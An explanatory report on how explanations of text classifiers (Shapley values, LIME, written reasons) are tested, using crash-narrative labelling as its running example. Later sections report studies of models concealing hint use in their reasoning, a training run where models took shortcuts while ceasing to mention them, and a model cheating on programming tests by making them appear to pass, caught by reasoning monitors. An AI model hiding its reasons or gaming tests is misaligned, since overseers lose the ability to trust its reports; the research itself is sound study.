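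There are 43,680 ways to choose three decisive words from a 65-word narrative. A classifier that returns only YES or NO gives at most one bit of information per run, so distinguishing them all takes at least 16 runs. Picking out ten words from a 6,000-word report takes at least 104. These minimums assume that the classifier's answers never vary and that the analyst chooses each test perfectly. Random variation in the answers raises them. The limit hardly matters for a short police narrative, but it could for a nuclear event report.

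### Fixing the question first

The scores can be correct despite these results. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (2024) describes an explanation method as calculating a statistic of a function, just as an average is a statistic of a set of numbers. An average income can be correct, but it doesn't measure how many people are poor. Likewise, 0.30 correctly measures how much "the queue" adds on average over all orders, but it can mislead someone who uses it to answer a different question.

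Sarpong and Commey similarly recommend that any paper reporting Shapley values name the variant it calculated. They describe one common variant as showing how the prediction would change if an input took its baseline value. That description is loose, because removing "the queue" from the full narrative lowers A's probability by 0.50 and B's by 0.30, although its Shapley value is 0.30 for both. A Shapley value averages such changes across different combinations of inputs, and the driver's question concerns only one combination.

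Specifying the question usually points to a more direct calculation. For the driver, that calculation is to run the classifier once without the phrase. Shapley values are a sensible choice if the task is to divide a total among several words, though it is hard to think of a decision about a crash that requires this.

Another response is to change the model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) accepts that methods for explaining a model after training can succeed in principle, but argues that standard training rewards only good predictions and so does not tie the model's calculation to the quantities an explanation reports. An agency could train or buy a model designed to have that connection, but it would still have to check that the model's precision and recall were good enough for the job.

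### Checking explanations that someone else supplies

In the cases discussed so far, the analyst calculates the scores. An agency that rents a classifier may instead receive an explanation from the supplier with each label, and the supplier can make these explanations look harmless.

In *The Bouncer Problem*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) compare such a supplier to a club bouncer who turns people away on unlawful grounds and blames their white shoes. A person turned away can confirm that their shoes are white and that the bouncer refused them, but not that he refuses everyone in white shoes. Le Merrer and Trédan prove that a single explanation from a remote service can't show whether the service used a detail that the explanation omits, because an honest service could have given the same explanation.

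If a service's decisions depend on details that its explanations always leave out, there must be two possible applicants who match on every other detail but get different decisions. Such a contradictory pair may be hard to find. Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on a German set of 1,000 credit applicants, then swapped four sensitive details between applicants, including age and sex, and left everything else the same. The prediction changed in 4.25% of cases on average, and in 0.27% when they swapped only the entry for sex and marital status. At these rates, someone who wanted to be 99% sure of finding a contradiction would need to test more than a hundred pairs with all four details swapped, or well over a thousand with only sex and marital status swapped.

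An agency can check an explanation more easily than a credit applicant can, because it can write its own pairs of test narratives. If the supplier says that the words "queue from an earlier crash" produced the flag, the agency can submit the narrative in capitals and again in lower case. If the label changes, the explanation was incomplete. But the agency has to suspect that capitalization matters before it can test for it, and the supplier may limit the number of queries. The driver of Unit 2 has only one letter and no access to the classifier, so they cannot run such tests. Le Merrer and Trédan suggest that researchers develop cryptographic proofs of explanations, like those that let customers verify that a remote server still holds their files.

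Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, consider an auditor who has a collection of decisions and their explanations. They treat each explanation as a simple rule that should hold for records similar to the one explained. The auditor checks a rule by counting how often it disagrees with the classifier on other similar records, and then estimates what share of the explanations are wrong too often.

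The number of records the auditor needs depends mainly on λ, the share of all records that falls within the smallest region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that, for any auditing procedure, some cases require roughly 1/λ records or more. They also describe a procedure that works with a number of records proportional to 1/λ, apart from factors that depend on the precision the auditor wants. If every explanation applied to at least one record in a thousand, a state's crash database would have more than enough records.

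With many inputs, though, the region an explanation covers can become tiny. In one example, any straight-line explanation of certain records must either be wrong for at least a sixth of its region or cover at most 3^(1−d) of all records, where d is the number of inputs. With 16 inputs, that is about one record in 14 million. A region that small would probably contain none of the five million usable narratives in Texas. The example is artificial, but language models use far more than 16 numbers to represent a sentence.

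Two features of the proof limit how far it applies to an agency. It excludes Shapley values, which don't come with a region in which they should hold, and it assumes that the auditor can use only the records that turn up. LIME's explanations are meant to hold for texts with words missing, such as "Unit 2 failed to slow for from an earlier crash". Officers almost never write such texts, but an auditor who can submit texts to the model can create as many as necessary. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that auditors need more access to the model, and that groups of affected people who merely pool their letters can never guarantee that the explanations are true. The European Court's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* ruling could provide some of that access, because it lets a court or data protection authority see information that a company calls a trade secret.

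### When the two sides want different things

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) combine the technical problems with an argument about incentives in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. They call a situation cooperative when everyone involved has the same goal, as when engineers debug a model. They call it adversarial when the provider and the recipient of an explanation have opposed interests, as when a loan applicant wants to contest a bank's refusal.

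They argue that people want explanations so that they can contest a decision, get a better result next time or decide whether to trust the system, and that a false explanation helps with none of these. In their view, though, a complex model has no single true reason for a decision. Different methods, settings and reference data produce different explanations, and there is often no objective reason to prefer one. A provider who expects a challenge can therefore choose the explanation that is hardest to attack, and the recipient can't show that it is wrong.

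Bordt and colleagues demonstrate this latitude on small tables of data. With a common type of model for credit risk, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. On diabetes records, two types of model agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP scores could be quite different even for a patient on whom they agreed. The study used no text, though a narrative can also be edited in many ways.

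They add that an examiner who can query the model should ignore the supplied explanations and test the model directly. This is good advice for checking whether a classifier treats two police forces differently. But they also call the explanations useless in that case, which seems too strong. For a report of several thousand words, even an explanation from an interested party gives the examiner something to test first.

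Most of the argument about incentives does not apply when an agency explains its own classifier to its own analyst, because both want correct labels. The analyst has the narrative, can rerun the classifier, and loses nothing by reporting that an explanation made no sense. Bordt and colleagues limit their criticism to adversarial situations and expect explanations to help in cooperative ones.

The ambiguity remains, however, because none of the proofs about scores depends on anyone's motives. Two honest analysts will still get different scores if one deletes "the queue" and the other replaces it with "traffic". Interests inside an agency can also diverge. A manager who has promised to clear a backlog may prefer explanations that persuade analysts to accept labels quickly, and so may a supplier hoping to renew a contract.

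An explanation's role can also change after it is written. Suppose the analyst stores the highlighted words to help a colleague, and a year later a regulator cites them in a letter suspending the driver's licence. The agency must now defend that decision, and the driver has good reason to ask why it chose that method and that filler. The agency can defend those choices more easily if it made them before it saw the record and recorded them in the audit trail. It could also let the driver propose edits to the narrative and run the edited versions on the stored model, so that the agency does not choose every test itself.

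## Tests of whether explanations match the model

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that certain scoring methods must fail on some models, but only experiments can show how often explanations fail on the models people use. Researchers have no list of a language model's true reasons to check an explanation against, so they turn the explanation into a prediction, such as "the label will change without these words", and test whether the model behaves that way, though every version of this test can give the wrong result.

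### Removing words and keeping words

In 2020, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues released ERASER, a benchmark of seven text collections in which people had marked the passages that justified each label. Researchers still use two of its measures:

comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the highlighted words)

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(highlighted words alone)

Here p is the probability that the classifier assigns to the label it chose for the full text. If the classifier relied on the highlighted words, removing them should lower p sharply, and keeping only those words should barely change it. A good explanation therefore has high comprehensiveness and, confusingly, low sufficiency. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) calculates both for the top 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of words, so that the result does not depend on one cut-off.

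In the Shapley example, the invented classifier gave the full narrative a score of 0.90. Removing "an earlier crash" lowered the score to 0.20, so the phrase has a comprehensiveness of 0.70, which is good. Removing "the queue" instead lowered it to 0.40. If these two phrases are the only candidates, the sufficiency of "an earlier crash" is 0.50, which is poor. The high score depends on "an earlier crash" but also requires "the queue".

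When an officer gives the same information twice, either mention may be enough for a YES, so removing one may change nothing. *Lost in Interpretation* (2026) warns of this pattern when a model labels a non-English text and explains the label in English. The evidence cited in the explanation can be convincing on its own even though the model could have reached the same label from other parts of the text.

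An agency whose supplier returns only labels can use Sun's version, which counts how often the label changes. Sun also removes the same number of words for every method. Otherwise a method that highlights whole phrases would look better than one that highlights single words because it deletes more text.

Both measures share a weakness with deletion scores: the output may fall because deleting words breaks the sentence. A tester can estimate this effect by deleting the same number of words at random, though random deletions may damage the grammar less.

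Another remedy, called ROAR, deletes the highlighted words from the training texts and retrains the classifier, so that it has trained on texts with gaps. But the retrained classifier is a different model from the one that flagged Unit 2. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* accepts a removal test as valid only if the developer trained the model on texts altered in the same way. RoBERTa learned to fill in words hidden behind a marker, so replacing a word with the marker should disrupt its predictions less than deleting the word. Fine-tuning on complete narratives may weaken that advantage.

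### How the choice of test decides the winner

A further test, called infidelity, checks the size of each score. The tester removes various words, adds up their scores to predict the fall in probability, and averages (predicted fall − actual fall)² over all the removals. Lower is better. For the invented classifier, the predictions are:

| Phrases removed | Actual fall | Predicted by Shapley values | Predicted by deletion scores |
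|---|---|---|---|
| "the queue" | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| "an earlier crash" | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Both | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.20 |

The Shapley values do better than the deletion scores if all three removals count equally, with an infidelity of 0.027 against 0.053. If only single-phrase removals count, the deletion scores have an infidelity of 0 and the Shapley values 0.040. Comprehensiveness can't distinguish between the two methods, because both rank "an earlier crash" first.

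In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show that any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They conclude that the general idea of faithfulness doesn't settle every choice in designing a test, so whoever runs one has to justify its design by how the explanation will be used. The driver of Unit 2 wants to know what would have happened without one phrase, which is a reason to count only single removals. Someone dividing the whole 0.80 among several phrases has reason to count the removal of both.

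Some tests inherently favour certain methods. Sarpong and Commey list one that checks whether the scores add up to the total change in output. Shapley values always pass this test by definition, so a pass is not evidence that a supplier's explanations are faithful to the agency's classifier.

### Planting a shortcut

A tester can also create a case with a known answer. Suppose the tester adds the meaningless code "R7" to some training narratives, labels all of those YES, and trains the classifier. If adding "R7" to other narratives then changes the classifier's output from NO to YES, the classifier has learned the shortcut, and a faithful explanation of those outputs should rank "R7" as the most influential term or close to it.

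Bastings, Ebert and colleagues applied this design to film reviews and toxic online comments in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2022). Some of the most popular scoring methods did poorly even on simple shortcuts. For BERT, an older relative of RoBERTa, the size of the gradient worked remarkably well, although many researchers considered it too simple. An agency therefore can't assume that a more elaborate method is better at finding what its classifier has learned.

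*Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) planted actors' names in film reviews. Its examples without planted names show how much explanation methods can differ. In a negative review containing the words "then God bless Steve Hawkes", LIME scored "then" highest, while the paper's own method, which traces the model's attention layers, scored "bless" highest. In a review that ended "Rating: 4/10", the paper's method gave "10" a score of 0.869. The rating is a natural shortcut because it determines the label without the rest of the review.

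Planted shortcuts tend to be easier to find than natural ones. Word-importance scores are well suited to showing a single odd word, such as a planted "R7", so a method that finds that word every time could still miss a classifier's reliance on capital letters.

### Randomising the model or the labels

An explanation method should give different results for a trained model and for the same model with its parameters replaced by random numbers. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this on image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). Some popular methods produced nearly the same picture for both, which means they were mostly tracing edges in the image. A text method with this fault might highlight "queue" and "crash" because the words are rare, regardless of how the classifier used them.

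Passing the test proves little, since a method that returned random scores would pass it too.

Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, randomised the labels instead. They trained BERT and a newer version, ModernBERT, on 8,000 artificial sequences of 20 items, such as full stops and commas in random order. There was nothing to learn, and the models did no better than guessing. The top-scored item should therefore fall anywhere in the sequence about equally often. But when they ran six attribution methods on ten trained copies of each model, every combination showed patterns too regular to be noise. On ModernBERT, plain gradients strongly favoured the start of the text, and integrated gradients favoured full stops over commas.

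Different methods showed different patterns for the same trained model, so the patterns can't be explained entirely by arbitrary habits the models picked up in training. This matters for crash records because police narratives follow a routine order. If most narratives in a database begin with "Unit 1", a method that favours the start of a text could put those words at the top of a chart, and an analyst might wrongly conclude that the classifier relies on them.

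### Predicting the response to an edit

Most of these tests suit word-importance scores better than written explanations. To test a written explanation, a tester can show it to an observer along with an edited narrative and ask which label the classifier will return. For example, if the explanation is "Unit 2 struck Unit 1 in a queue caused by a previous crash" and the edit changes the earlier crash to a breakdown, the observer would predict NO. The tester then runs the classifier on the edited narrative to check the prediction.

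The observer might have guessed correctly without the explanation, because anyone who knows what a secondary crash is would expect NO. The test therefore needs a second group of observers who see only the original narrative and its label. The difference in accuracy between the groups measures what the explanation added. If the edits change the narrative's meaning, a sensible explanation will look faithful even when the classifier relies on something irrelevant, such as capitalization. Only edits to that irrelevant feature will reveal that reliance. Results so far are mixed. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that written reasons helped observers predict a model's answers, while *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (2025) cites earlier work in which they often failed to give people an accurate picture of how a model would treat similar texts.

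A simpler version inserts a word that changes the label and checks whether the new explanation mentions that word. A model could pass by repeating the whole narrative in every explanation.

### Results for word-importance scores

Much of the early debate concerned attention weights. Jain and Wallace had found that very different weights could give the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter objected in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that Jain and Wallace had chosen the alternative weights separately for each text after training, which no real model can do. They argued that a fair comparison required training a whole model to use different weights consistently, which proved much harder. Jain and Wallace also expected an explanation to be close to the only possible account of a prediction, while Wiegreffe and Pinter thought a plausible account could still be useful. ERASER then tested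 explanation methods directly. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* still relies on ERASER's finding that methods such as LIME give more comprehensive explanations than attention does.

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared popular methods with one another and reported that they often disagreed, and that practitioners used improvised rules to choose between them. Two scores can differ and both be correct if the methods measure different things, as with "the queue," which has a Shapley value of 0.30 and a deletion score of 0.50. Still, Kamp and colleagues found that the method whose explanations differed most from the others was also the most biased. An analyst therefore has some reason to distrust an outlier, but less reason to trust methods that agree, because they may share a bias.

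Kamp and colleagues also review work on model size and training data. Heyen and colleagues (2024) applied LIME to four versions of the transformer DeBERTaV3, with 22 million to 304 million parameters. The explanations for larger versions were more faithful on most measures but no more plausible. Comprehensiveness scores didn't improve, which may be due more to the measure than to the models. Zhou and colleagues (2024) compared a 355-million-parameter RoBERTa with Vicuna, which has 13 billion parameters, and found no clear effect of size. The results depended heavily on the dataset and the method.

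Zhou and colleagues also found that more fine-tuning data usually made explanations more plausible but not more faithful. If Kentucky doubled its 14,885 training narratives, its analysts might find the highlighted words more sensible and trust them more, even if those words matched what RoBERTa was doing no better than before.

### Whether written reasons mention what changed the answer

Turpin, Michael and colleagues started the main line of research on written reasons with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 worked examples followed by a multiple-choice question. In one version of the prompt, the correct answer to every example was "(A)". The models then chose "(A)" more often on the new question, even when it was wrong, and wrote reasoning to support it. Across 13 tasks, the biased prompts lowered accuracy by as much as 36%. The researchers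 read 426 explanations for biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias.

A crash office could create the same problem by accident. If all five sample narratives in its prompt were secondary crashes, the model might favour YES and then explain each YES with a sentence about a queue.

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied the idea to models that write out long reasoning before they answer. The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain option. They then counted how often the model's reasoning mentioned using the hint in cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time.

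Those models are now old, and later measurements vary widely. *Lie to Me* (2026) ran a similar test on open-weight reasoning models, with Claude Sonnet judging whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged it in 84.9% of cases and OLMo-3-7B-Think in 56.9%. Longer reasoning did not consistently acknowledge the hint more often. The median length was 951 tokens (words or word fragments) for GPT-OSS-120B and 3,818 for OLMo. The studies used different models and judges, so the higher figures don't show that the field has improved by that much.

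*Lie to Me* also reports a rougher count based on keywords, and its result is more troubling for an agency. By that count, GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in its reasoning 93.0% of the time and in its final answer 0.0% of the time. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which hints had influenced twelve open-weight models. The models mentioned the hint only in their reasoning in 55.4% of these cases and nowhere in 11.8%. A person who read only the answer would have learned of the hint in about a third of the cases.

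The explanation that Zhang and Chen's Kentucky prompt asked for is part of the model's final answer. An agency that stores that explanation but discards the model's reasoning may lose the text more likely to show what influenced the label. To store the reasoning, the agency needs a supplier that releases it or an open model running on its own machines.

In hint tests, some switches to the hinted answer happen by chance, because a model can give a different answer each time it runs. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing faithfulness tests don't suit written reasons, partly because they treat a single run as conclusive. It adds that asking for an explanation can make a model's answers worse, in which case the tester is studying a different classifier from the one the agency uses.

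More mentions of a hint don't necessarily mean more faithful reasoning. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) altered models' internal numbers to make them acknowledge hints more often when answering difficult science questions. Of the models with reported overall rates, only Gemma-3 12B changed substantially. Even a real increase could mean that the alteration drew the model's attention to that hint without making it disclose more of its other reasons. After the alteration, the rate at which models used a hint without mentioning it still ranged from about 19% to 77%, depending largely on the kind of hint.

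Training can also teach a model to leave things out of its written reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts, or ways to earn a high score without doing the task properly, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26% during training, while words about shortcuts in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

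The run was small and not part of any production model. But mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. An agency could cause the same change on a small scale by fine-tuning a model on the explanations its reviewers liked best. If reviewers marked down every explanation that referred to the officer's secondary-crash box, the model might stop mentioning the box but still use it.

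### Comparing kinds of explanation

Few studies test several kinds of explanation on the same model, but Madsen, Chandar and Reddy tested three in *Are Self-Explanations from Large Language Models Faithful?* (2024). They had a model label a text, then asked it for the most important words, a version with the decisive words blanked out, or an edit that would reverse the label. A new session with no memory of the first then labelled the altered text. If the label didn't change as the explanation implied, the explanation had failed.

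No type of explanation was consistently the most faithful. On sentiment, counterfactual edits were the most faithful for Llama 2, important words for Mistral, and blanked-out versions of the text for Falcon 40B. An agency that picked a type from a published ranking would therefore have to test it on its own model and task. The models are several generations old, but that advice applies whichever model an agency uses.

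*Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) tests newer models on entity resolution, which means deciding whether two records describe the same thing, as when an agency matches a crash report to a hospital admission. The study asked each model to score how much each detail mattered and to give changes that would reverse its answer, then measured how far the most important details overlapped with the changed ones. The overlap was small for ChatGPT-5, even smaller for Llama 3.1, and larger for Claude 4.6. Changing the prompt affected how stable the scores were but did not consistently increase the overlap.

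Low overlap shows that the two explanations don't support each other, though both could be correct. In the running example, "an earlier crash" has the highest score, but deleting only "the queue" also changes the label to NO. High overlap doesn't prove that the explanations are faithful either, because a model could produce the same false explanation twice.

*Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) compares written explanations with SHAP values on financial tables. The three models it tested were poor classifiers, averaging between 0.53 and 0.64 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model that barely separates bankrupt companies from sound ones may not have stable reasons for its predictions, so the comparison is weak evidence about a crash classifier with an F1 of 0.90. SHAP is itself only an explanation of the model, so agreement with it can't show that a written reason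 is true.

The same difficulty affects attempts to train models to explain themselves better. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) builds its training examples from the single word that an attribution method scores highest. The paper calls these examples pseudo-faithful because truly faithful ones aren't available. A model trained on them could learn to repeat what the attribution method would report, including its mistakes.

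### Finding errors with partly faithful explanations

Many researchers accept these results and still use the methods. They reply that an engineer looking for faults needs only a clue, which can be checked by running the classifier again. LIME did not fully explain Ribeiro and colleagues' classifier of online messages, but it highlighted the word "Posting", which was enough to expose the problem.

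Good evidence supports this reply. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that cheated on programming tasks by making tests appear to pass (*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, 2025). A monitoring model that saw only this model's actions caught 60% of the cheating, while one that also read its reasoning caught 95%. Guan, Wang and colleagues also describe such monitoring as effective in *Monitoring Monitorability*, but warn that changes in training could undermine it, as the penalty did at Google. In the hint study, someone who read both the reasoning and the answer would have found the hint in about 88% of the 10,506 cases.

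Explanations may also help an office find wrong labels. *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* checked language models' explanations of text classifications against simple linear classifiers, whose weights show which words count for and against a label. Explanations of wrong labels differed systematically from explanations of correct ones. A crash office could run a similar check with a weighted word count, and have a person review a record when the model's explanation cites words that usually count against the label the model chose.

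Explanations can help an office find wrong labels even if they aren't faithful to the model, as long as explanations of wrong labels look different from explanations of correct ones. Jacovi and Goldberg's system of highlighted punctuation would meet that standard. An office that finds errors this way shouldn't quote the sentences in those explanations to the driver of Unit 2 as the reasons for the flag.

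The reply also holds only when an explanation mentions the officer's tick box, which gives the analyst something to test. If the explanation omits the tick box, the model may still have used it. In the final answers of GPT-OSS-120B, the omission of a hint gave no information about whether the model had used it.

### From film reviews to crash narratives

Most of these results come from film reviews, online comments, news and quiz questions. The results for BERT and RoBERTa are relevant to agencies because agencies fine-tune models of the same type and size, but the texts differ. A negative film review may make its point ten times, so removing one word changes little. A 16-word crash narrative may contain the decisive fact only once, and deleting it removes a fifth of the text, so broken grammar is likely to distort the result more than it would in a film review.

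The categories differ too. "Terrible" suggests a negative film review wherever it appears, so a score for that one word describes its role fairly well. But whether a crash is secondary depends on a link between the collision, a queue and an earlier crash. A method's success at finding the important words in film reviews doesn't show that it can represent that link.

The quiz results may also apply to classifiers that receive coded fields along with the narrative, as Chen and colleagues' model did in Michigan. If the input includes "secondary crash: no", the model may follow the officer's entry, as it might follow a professor's opinion in a quiz, but give a reason based only on the narrative. An agency can test for this by changing the entry, leaving the narrative alone, and checking whether the label changes to match. If it does and the reason never mentions the entry, the reason is unfaithful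 in the same way as in the quiz studies. This could happen more or less often than in a quiz, because following the officer's entry is often sensible.

Studies of safety records have used explanation methods more often than they have tested them. Chen and colleagues review crash research that used SHAP, gradients and written reasoning, and they describe ensuring faithful explanations as a notable gap. They edited drivers' age and distraction in their own model's input to show how it responds, but they had no explanations to compare with the responses.

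*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) uses reports that companies file about crashes involving their self-driving vehicles. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed written rules to label each crash by whether a reasonable person would report it to the police. Jang made twelve kinds of edit to 50 narratives. Adding a fact that the rules count as a reason to report, such as an injury, raised the label in 94–100% of cases. Edits that the rules say to ignore still changed the label in about 18% of cases. Renaming the company that operated the vehicle changed it in 14%.

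Jang tested the labels, not explanations of them, but the result casts doubt on the common shortcut of presenting a model's instructions as the reason for its decision. Jang's rules told the model to ignore a change in the company's name, so an agency that quoted them to explain a label would have been wrong in the cases where the name changed the label. The model also departed from its instructions when deciding which vehicle hit the other. It was told to judge only from where the vehicles made contact, but it identified the self-driving vehicle as the striking one in 7 of the 26 crashes where the coded contact points indicated this. The company's own staff had written those narratives, and Jang concludes that the model drifted towards their version of events.

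## Experiments with people who review classifications

An explanation can match the model perfectly without helping an analyst decide whether a flag is right. Most rules on government AI depend on human review to catch mistakes, so it matters whether explanations help reviewers do that. Researchers test this by showing people a model's answers, some of them wrong, with and without explanations.

### Two ways to get a review wrong

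*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) defines appropriate reliance as accepting a correct output or correcting a wrong one. Over-reliance is failing to correct a wrong output, and under-reliance is failing to accept a correct one. An analyst would over-rely by keeping the secondary-crash flag when roadworks had caused the queue, and under-rely by removing the flag from a true secondary crash.

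Overall accuracy can hide over-reliance. A reviewer who accepted all 428 of RoBERTa's flags in Kentucky without reading anything would be right 91% of the time but would catch none of the 38 errors. On these records, an explanation that only made reviewers trust the classifier more could look like an improvement.

Counting how often people agree with the model has a different flaw. People may agree because they would have given the same answer anyway, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out. Some researchers therefore ask people for an answer first, then show them the model's answer and count how often they switch. The most informative experiments report results separately for correct and wrong model outputs.

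### Can people learn to predict a classifier?

An analyst who sees enough explanations might learn how the classifier behaves and where it tends to fail. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested this with 32 trained undergraduates, using excerpts from film reviews and records of people's incomes. In one test, the students studied 16 examples with the model's labels and predicted its labels for new ones, then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted again. In another, they predicted how the model would label an edited example. Hase and Bansal chose examples so that the model was wrong on half of them, which meant nobody could succeed just by working out the true label.

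The students predicted the model's label for film reviews correctly 63% of the time before they saw explanations, and none of the five explanation methods clearly improved on that. LIME raised accuracy by one percentage point, with a margin of error of almost ten points either way, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. On the income records, LIME raised accuracy by 11 points. The students also rated how well each explanation showed the model's reasons, and Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with better predictions. An office that chooses the method its analysts like best could easily choose one that doesn't help.

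In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) gave their 173 participants more chance to learn. The classifiers separated genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. For each review, participants guessed the label, then edited the text to lower the classifier's confidence, watching the result change as they typed. They saw highlighted words on the 20 training reviews but not on the ten test reviews.

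Highlights didn't improve participants' guesses, even for a readable classifier based on weighted word counts. Following the calculation behind one label is evidently much easier than predicting the next label. For BERT, people who had trained without explanations reversed the label on 12% of test reviews, compared with 8% for those who had trained with LIME and 14% for those who had trained with integrated gradients. Neither difference was statistically significant.

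A general description of the model worked better. Arora and colleagues trained a word-count classifier to copy BERT's labels, then showed people the 20 words that counted most towards each label, along with highlights from the copy. They reversed 32% of BERT's labels in the test. A crash office could give new analysts a similar list. The analysts might learn from it that "earlier" tends to trigger a flag, but not how context changes its effect.

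### Highlighted words and joint decisions

Analysts need to decide whether a classifier's label is right, and rarely need to predict what the label will be. In many early studies, people made better decisions with a model's explanations than without any AI. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that the models in those studies were far more accurate than the people. In one study of fake reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the model 87%, and people with the model's help 75%, so people would have done better by accepting every label.

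Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally good. Around 100 people in each condition judged whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative. People alone were right 82% of the time, and the model, RoBERTa, was right 84% of the time. When people saw RoBERTa's label and a confidence score, they were right 89% of the time. When they also saw LIME highlights, they were right 88% of the time, which was not a significant change. Book reviews and questions from a law school admission test showed the same pattern.

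On the beer reviews, highlighting words that supported RoBERTa's label made people more accurate when the label was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the effects roughly cancelled out. On book reviews, people did better with highlights even when RoBERTa was wrong, perhaps because most of its mistakes there were obvious. RoBERTa's confidence scores were a poor guide to how often it was right, so Bansal and colleagues corrected them before showing them to participants.

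Similar past cases may help reviewers more than highlights do. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with non-experts in which similar examples were the only kind of explanation that improved performance, both on a text task and on tabular data.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured effects in Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The shortfall was slightly larger for decisions between fixed options (g = −0.27). Explanations from the AI made no significant difference on average, so Bansal and colleagues' result is typical. However, the experiments varied enormously, and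 most predate current language models.

The analysis also found that when people alone were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was more accurate, adding people made its results worse (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to distrust the AI. This is mildly encouraging for crash records, because a trained analyst with time to read a narrative is probably better than RoBERTa at spotting secondary crashes.

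### An interface for hospital incident reports

Hospital incident reports resemble crash records more than beer reviews do. In *A Machine Learning Approach with Human-AI Collaboration for Automated Classification*, Chen, Cohen and colleagues (2024; not the team behind the Michigan crash study) trained a classifier on reports from a hospital's maternity units. It used the numbers RoBERTa produced from each report's text to sort reports into seven types, such as medication or equipment problems, and classified 95 of 126 test reports correctly.

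Chen and colleagues then designed a screen for the staff who file reports. A nurse would type the narrative, and the screen would show the two most probable types with their probabilities and highlight the words that LIME scored as influential. The nurse would then choose the type and say whether the classifier was right. They did not test the screen with users, so their study can't show whether the highlights would help or make over-reliance worse.

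To measure the quality of the highlights, two graduate students judged whether any highlighted word was relevant to the predicted type. The classifier was right on 84% of the 93 reports with a relevant highlighted word and on 52% of the 33 without one. An office could send those 33 reports to a reviewer, who would then see 16 of the classifier's 31 errors.

The highlights for the other 15 errors looked sensible. In one, the classifier labelled an equipment problem as a medication problem, and LIME highlighted "pitocin", a drug given in labour, along with "pump". A reviewer who trusted relevant highlights would probably miss errors like this. An office should also compare the warning sign with a simpler one, such as a low probability, by reading the 33 reports with the lowest probabilities.

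### Explanations written by language models

Fluent sentences might persuade people more than highlighted words do. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 adults eight factual questions with two possible answers each. A fictional AI called Theta answered every question and got half wrong. The researchers varied whether Theta's answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

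| Theta's answer came with | People agreed when it was right | People agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| An explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Both | 80% | 77% |

Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong, so participants agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones when the answers came without explanations or sources. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources helped participants tell right answers from wrong ones, although 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. The sources were genuine and mostly accurate, so invented or irrelevant ones might not help.

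Some explanations of wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Brazil was described as having more than two-thirds of South America's population, but the figures given were 213 million and 430 million, which is about half. People accepted 70% of wrong answers with an inconsistent explanation and 83% of those with a consistent one. Only three explanations contained contradictions, and Kim and colleagues did not insert them deliberately, so something else about those questions may have contributed to the difference. Still, an office that edits a model's explanations for readability could remove one of the few clues that a label is wrong.

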